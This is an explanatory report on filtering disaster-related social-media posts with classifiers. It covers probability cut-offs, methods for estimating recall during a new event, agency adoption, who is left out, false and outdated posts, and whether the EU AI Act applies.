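Many classifiers flag a post if its estimated probability of being, say, a rescue request exceeds 0.5. That cut-off makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Let m be the cost of missing a request, c the cost of reading an unwanted post, and p the probability that a post is a request. Rejecting the post has an expected cost of p × m, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Flagging is the better choice when the first is larger, which means when

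p > c ÷ (c + m)

If missing a request is 500 times as bad as spending five seconds on an irrelevant post, the team should read every post with a probability above 1 in 501, or 0.2%, of being a request. Most people would probably put the ratio higher than 500 when lives are at stake. In practice, the team will run out of reading time long before it reaches the ideal cut-off, so the number of people on shift usually determines how far down the list it gets.

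The formula also needs well-calibrated probabilities, and label shift can make them inaccurate in a new event. If requests are ten times as common at Harnby as in the past floods, a post that the classifier rates at 0.1% has a true probability of about 1%. The team should read that post, but a cut-off of 0.2% rejects it.

Scores can also fall because people in the new event use unfamiliar words. The team might have chosen a cut-off of 0.6 because 90% of rescue requests in past floods scored above it. If people at Harnby write "marooned" where the training posts had "stuck", perhaps only 60% of their requests would score above the cut-off. The controller would see only a shorter list of requests, and could easily mistake it for a quieter night.

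Some teams may prefer to read a fixed number of posts, such as the 200 highest-scoring ones each hour. Only the order of the scores then matters, so it isn't a problem if they are all too high or too low for a whole event. The workload also stays steady. However, if 300 people ask for rescue in one hour, a reader who stops at 200 posts will miss at least a third of them, even with a perfect ranking. A fixed score cut-off would have produced a longer list, from which the team could have seen that it needed more readers.

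### Checking the filter in the first hours

A team can find out how well its filter works on the new event only by labelling some of that event's posts. The sample has to include posts that the filter rejected, because the flagged ones don't show how many relevant posts it missed.

The simplest check has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample from everything collected so far, and hide the filter's decisions from the people who label it.
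2. Calculate the filter's recall separately for each category that matters, because an overall figure would mostly reflect common categories such as weather reports.
3. Repeat the check with new posts every few hours, and whenever the event changes, for instance when rescue gives way to clean-up.

The difficulty is that urgent posts are rare. If requests make up 2% of posts, the team has to label about 2,500 posts to find 50 requests. If the filter flagged 40 of these, its estimated recall is 0.80, with a 95% margin of error of

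1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50) = 0.11

The true recall could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. At the speed of AIDR's volunteers in Pakistan, 2,500 labels would take nearly 15 hours, and by then people might be posting about different things. Finding 50 reports of missing or found people would take almost 9,000 labels if such reports were as common as they are in HumAID.

A smaller sample can still reveal a serious failure. Among 500 posts, the team would expect to find about ten requests. If the filter had flagged only three of the ten, the team could be confident that its true recall was below 0.80, because a filter with that recall would flag so few in fewer than one sample in 1,000. The team wouldn't know whether the recall was 0.20 or 0.50, but either would justify lowering the cut-off or reading all the posts from the worst-hit streets.

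If responders already read every post the filter flags, the team can save some effort by labelling only rejected posts. Suppose the filter flags 600 of 10,000 posts and responders find 160 requests among them. The team labels 500 of the 9,400 rejected posts. If none is a request, a standard approximation puts the highest plausible share of requests among the rejected posts at 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. The filter has then missed at most about 56 requests, and its recall is at least 0.74. If two of the 500 are requests, the best estimate is 38 missed requests and a recall of 0.81, but the plausible range for recall is 0.54 to 0.97. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the rejected posts, so the team still has to label many of them.

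A quicker check is to search all the posts for "trapped", "roof" and "boat", pick out the real requests, and count how many the filter had flagged. If the search finds 50 requests and the filter flagged 40 of them, its estimated recall is again 0.80, and the team may have read only a few hundred posts. The estimate is accurate only if the filter is as likely to flag requests with those words as requests without them. It is probably more likely to flag requests with them, since they are the most obvious words, so the estimate will tend to be too high. The check is therefore most useful when the estimate is low, because a filter that misses half of the requests that mention a roof is unlikely to do better on the rest.

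Teams could also build the check into ordinary work by adding one rejected post to the queue for every 19 flagged ones. Each reader would then check about 430 rejected posts per shift, which would take 5% of their reading time. The sample would cover the whole shift rather than one moment, and any missed request in it would reach a responder at once.

None of these checks covers posts that the original query missed. A team could get some idea of those by running a few searches with different words, or by asking callers to the emergency number whether they have also posted online and then looking for their posts.

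### How agencies use these tools

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on filtering, ranking and summarising disaster posts, but there are few documented deployments. Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025), in *Engage and Mobilize!*, conclude that social media has not transformed emergency management as fully as researchers had expected. They list reasons others have given, including information overload, doubts about quality, too much reliance on Twitter, and policies that discourage or prevent staff from using social media.

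AIDR is probably the best-known tool that has been used outside the laboratory. Besides its work for the UN's humanitarian office in Pakistan and its test during the Chile earthquake, it sorted text messages about HIV and AIDS for UNICEF in Zambia. No published study seems to have measured how many urgent messages it missed in any of these deployments, or how often responders acted on what it found.

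Emergency managers value social-media posts. Purohit's team surveyed about 150 practitioners in the United States and Europe between March and September 2022, interviewed 11 of them, and found that using social media had become a normal part of their work. People in local agencies rated it very highly, both for learning the extent and effects of a disaster and for informing the public. A 2014 survey across 32 European countries had found that emergency services used it mainly to send out information rather than to collect it.

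The 2022 survey probably overstates the enthusiasm somewhat, because Purohit and colleagues recruited people through professional mailing lists and LinkedIn, which tends to attract those already interested in social media. The survey was also done before free access to Twitter data ended.

*PIO Crisis Communication on Social Media Across Agencies* reports interviews with seven public information officers (who handle communication for government agencies) in the Mountain West of the United States. The officers considered it important to follow what the public was asking and saying, but time, staffing and platform constraints made it hard to keep up. Seven people are too few to generalise from, though larger surveys have also found a lack of staff.

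The newest evidence on demand comes from Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), which draws on workshops and interviews with dozens of emergency managers and other experts between December 2025 and March 2026. Participants identified 40 possible uses of AI and were by far the most interested in those that help a team understand what is happening, such as monitoring news and social media. They also worried about accuracy, privacy and security, and about staff relying too much on AI and too little on their own judgement.

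According to Aspen Digital, some staff already use language models through personal accounts, entering only public information, because their agency's rules are unclear. Public posts about a disaster fit that limit, so someone could easily sort a few hundred of them this way during an emergency without testing the prompt or recording which posts the model filtered out.

Agencies that want to buy a tool have many to choose from. The research organisation RAND counted 1,179 products with AI features from 717 companies, across 45 areas of emergency management. Many were built for general commercial use, and some work only alongside other tools. In *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) describe commercial products as extremely costly for a profession short of both staff and money. A small agency is unlikely to have anyone who can test a vendor's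 accuracy figures on events the product wasn't trained on.

In November 2026, Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) announced a large language model, fine-tuned on labelled posts from several disasters, that sorts posts by event type, informativeness and humanitarian information type. The model is still under development, and nobody has used it during an active disaster. The announcement includes no accuracy figures.

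The team behind it eventually wants an AI agent that emergency staff can talk to. This would be convenient but could make missed posts even harder to notice. A controller scrolling through a list can see that it is oddly short. If the controller instead asks the agent whether anyone is trapped on Mill Lane, and the classifier has labelled the only such post as sympathy, the agent may answer that there are no reports. It would be safer for the agent to search all the collected posts for the street name and state how many it searched.

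### People whose posts never arrive

Even a perfect classifier would give a distorted picture of who needs help, because many people never post. Some have no phone or account, and others have lost power or signal, perhaps where the damage is worst. Purohit and colleagues cite a review by Luna and Pennock that lists the skewed demographics of social-media users among the main challenges for emergency managers.

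A classifier's errors can widen the gap. Suppose 100 households need rescue in each of two districts of Harnby. In the first, 30 of them post in English, and the classifier has a recall of 0.80 for English. In the second, the power is out, so only ten post, five in English and five in a language for which recall is 0.40. The controller sees 24 requests from the first district and six from the second. Need looks four times as great in the first district, although it is the same in both. If the controller sends boats in proportion to the requests, the second district gets a fifth of the boats.

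The team can measure part of this distortion by labelling a separate sample for each language and comparing recall, although a rare language may provide too few requests for a useful estimate. Checking posts can't reveal the 90 households in the second district that didn't post, and a flooded district with very few posts may be the one that most needs a visit. The team therefore has to compare the posts with other information, such as emergency calls, maps of power cuts, or the number of people who normally live in each district.

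Teams can also miss requests for help because Twitter data is no longer free to access and people now use more platforms. The spread across platforms is a new difficulty for agencies, according to Purohit's interviews. If a team can collect posts from only one platform, and a third of the people asking for help online use it, a filter with a recall of 0.80 finds at most 27% of the online requests.

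A classifier trained on public tweets of a few dozen words may also have to sort text from other platforms, such as long posts in a neighbourhood group or comments that, like many in the Bangladesh test, make sense only when read with the post they answer. None of the large cross-event tests measured how well classifiers trained on Twitter do this, so a team should treat the first disaster on a new platform much like a new type of disaster and label a sample of its posts early.

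Wood (2025), in *The changing social media landscape and its implications for disaster response*, argues that emergency managers need to plan for changes in social media if digital communication is to be fair as well as useful. Part of that planning is telling people where to ask for help. In a 2010 survey for the American Red Cross, 69% of the online population expected national emergency agencies to monitor social media regularly so that they could respond promptly. Someone who believes this may post and wait instead of phoning. An agency that can't read every post reliably should therefore tell people, clearly and often, to call the emergency number if they are in danger.

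### False and outdated posts

A classifier labels what a post claims, whether or not the claim is true. An invented report of people under a collapsed wall can contain the same words as a real one, so a good classifier will flag both as urgent. False posts may rank higher than true ones, because someone who wants attention can choose more dramatic words than someone who is trapped and typing quickly.

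Outdated posts are a related problem, and they can spread without anyone intending harm. People may keep sharing the Mill Lane post for hours after a boat has collected the neighbours. Each copy looks like a new request unless the software links it to the original and shows when that first appeared. The team could then send a crew to an empty house, which is serious when there are few boats. Precision doesn't measure this problem, because the label "request for rescue" is correct for every copy.

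Practitioners in several studies say that checking information is a main obstacle to using social media. Purohit and colleagues add that many consider current methods for detecting misinformation inadequate because they miss too many misleading posts. Journalists have the same problem and mostly check posts by hand. The 24 European journalists in a study that Purohit's team summarises compared several sources, searched for earlier copies of photographs, and matched the places in videos against online maps. A responder could check a handful of posts this way, but not hundreds.

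*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* proposes to automate part of the check. A language model receives each post along with independent US Geological Survey estimates of an earthquake's impact at that location. It rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and gives a confidence score for that rating from 0 to 100. The software then writes separate reports for different combinations of plausibility and confidence, to keep doubtful claims apart from well-supported ones.

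The researchers applied this to more than 200,000 tweets about six earthquakes. They checked whether the ratings varied and whether the reports changed as a result, which doesn't show that posts rated plausible were more often true. The method is also weak for rescue requests because impact estimates describe a whole area. They can cast doubt on a report of collapsed buildings in an undamaged city, but they can't establish whether two people are stuck upstairs in one house. A true report of something unexpected may get a low rating for the same reason. The researchers recognise this and treat such posts as anomalies to verify rather than noise to discard, which seems right for anything that might be a request for help.

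### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra requirements on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. One category, point 5(d) of Annex III, covers systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients. It doesn't mention filters for social-media posts, so their status depends largely on what their makers intend them for.

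The act doesn't define an emergency call. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) draw on EU telecommunications law, under which an emergency communication goes from a person to an official answering point and can be a voice call, text message or video. The post from Mill Lane is addressed to anyone who follows the hashtag, so a filter that labels it probably isn't classifying an emergency call. A private message to an account that the answering point runs for emergencies might well count as an emergency call.

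Dispatch is the likelier way for a filter to become high-risk. The draft places software that processes social-media feeds to detect new trending topics outside the category, as long as it has no link to dispatching. It includes systems that alert services to an emergency only if they are specifically intended to help decide when or where to send help. Only the first row of this table is the European Commission's own example, and the others apply its reasoning:

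| Use of the software | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Detecting that "Harnby" is suddenly trending | Not high-risk |
| Grouping posts by information type for a daily overview | Probably not high-risk |
| Ranking rescue requests so that controllers send boats in that order | Probably high-risk |
| Judging the urgency of text messages sent to the emergency number | High-risk |

A system can be classified as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. One of the draft's examples is a wildfire system that recommends where to send crews but leaves the decision to staff. There are exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. For example, the draft exempts a tool that shows a commander where casualties are without evaluating who should get help first. By that logic, a filter that groups posts under headings has a better claim to an exception than one that gives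 each post a priority score.

A system cannot qualify for an exception if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Labelling the text of a post is probably not profiling, but scoring each author's reliability from their past posts to guard against false reports could be.

The rules for this category apply from 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025). The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems already in service by that December 2027 date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which would include most emergency services, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to the legal newsletter datalawgy's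 *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A service that retrains its filter during every disaster may have to comply sooner, if regulators treat retraining as a significant change of design.
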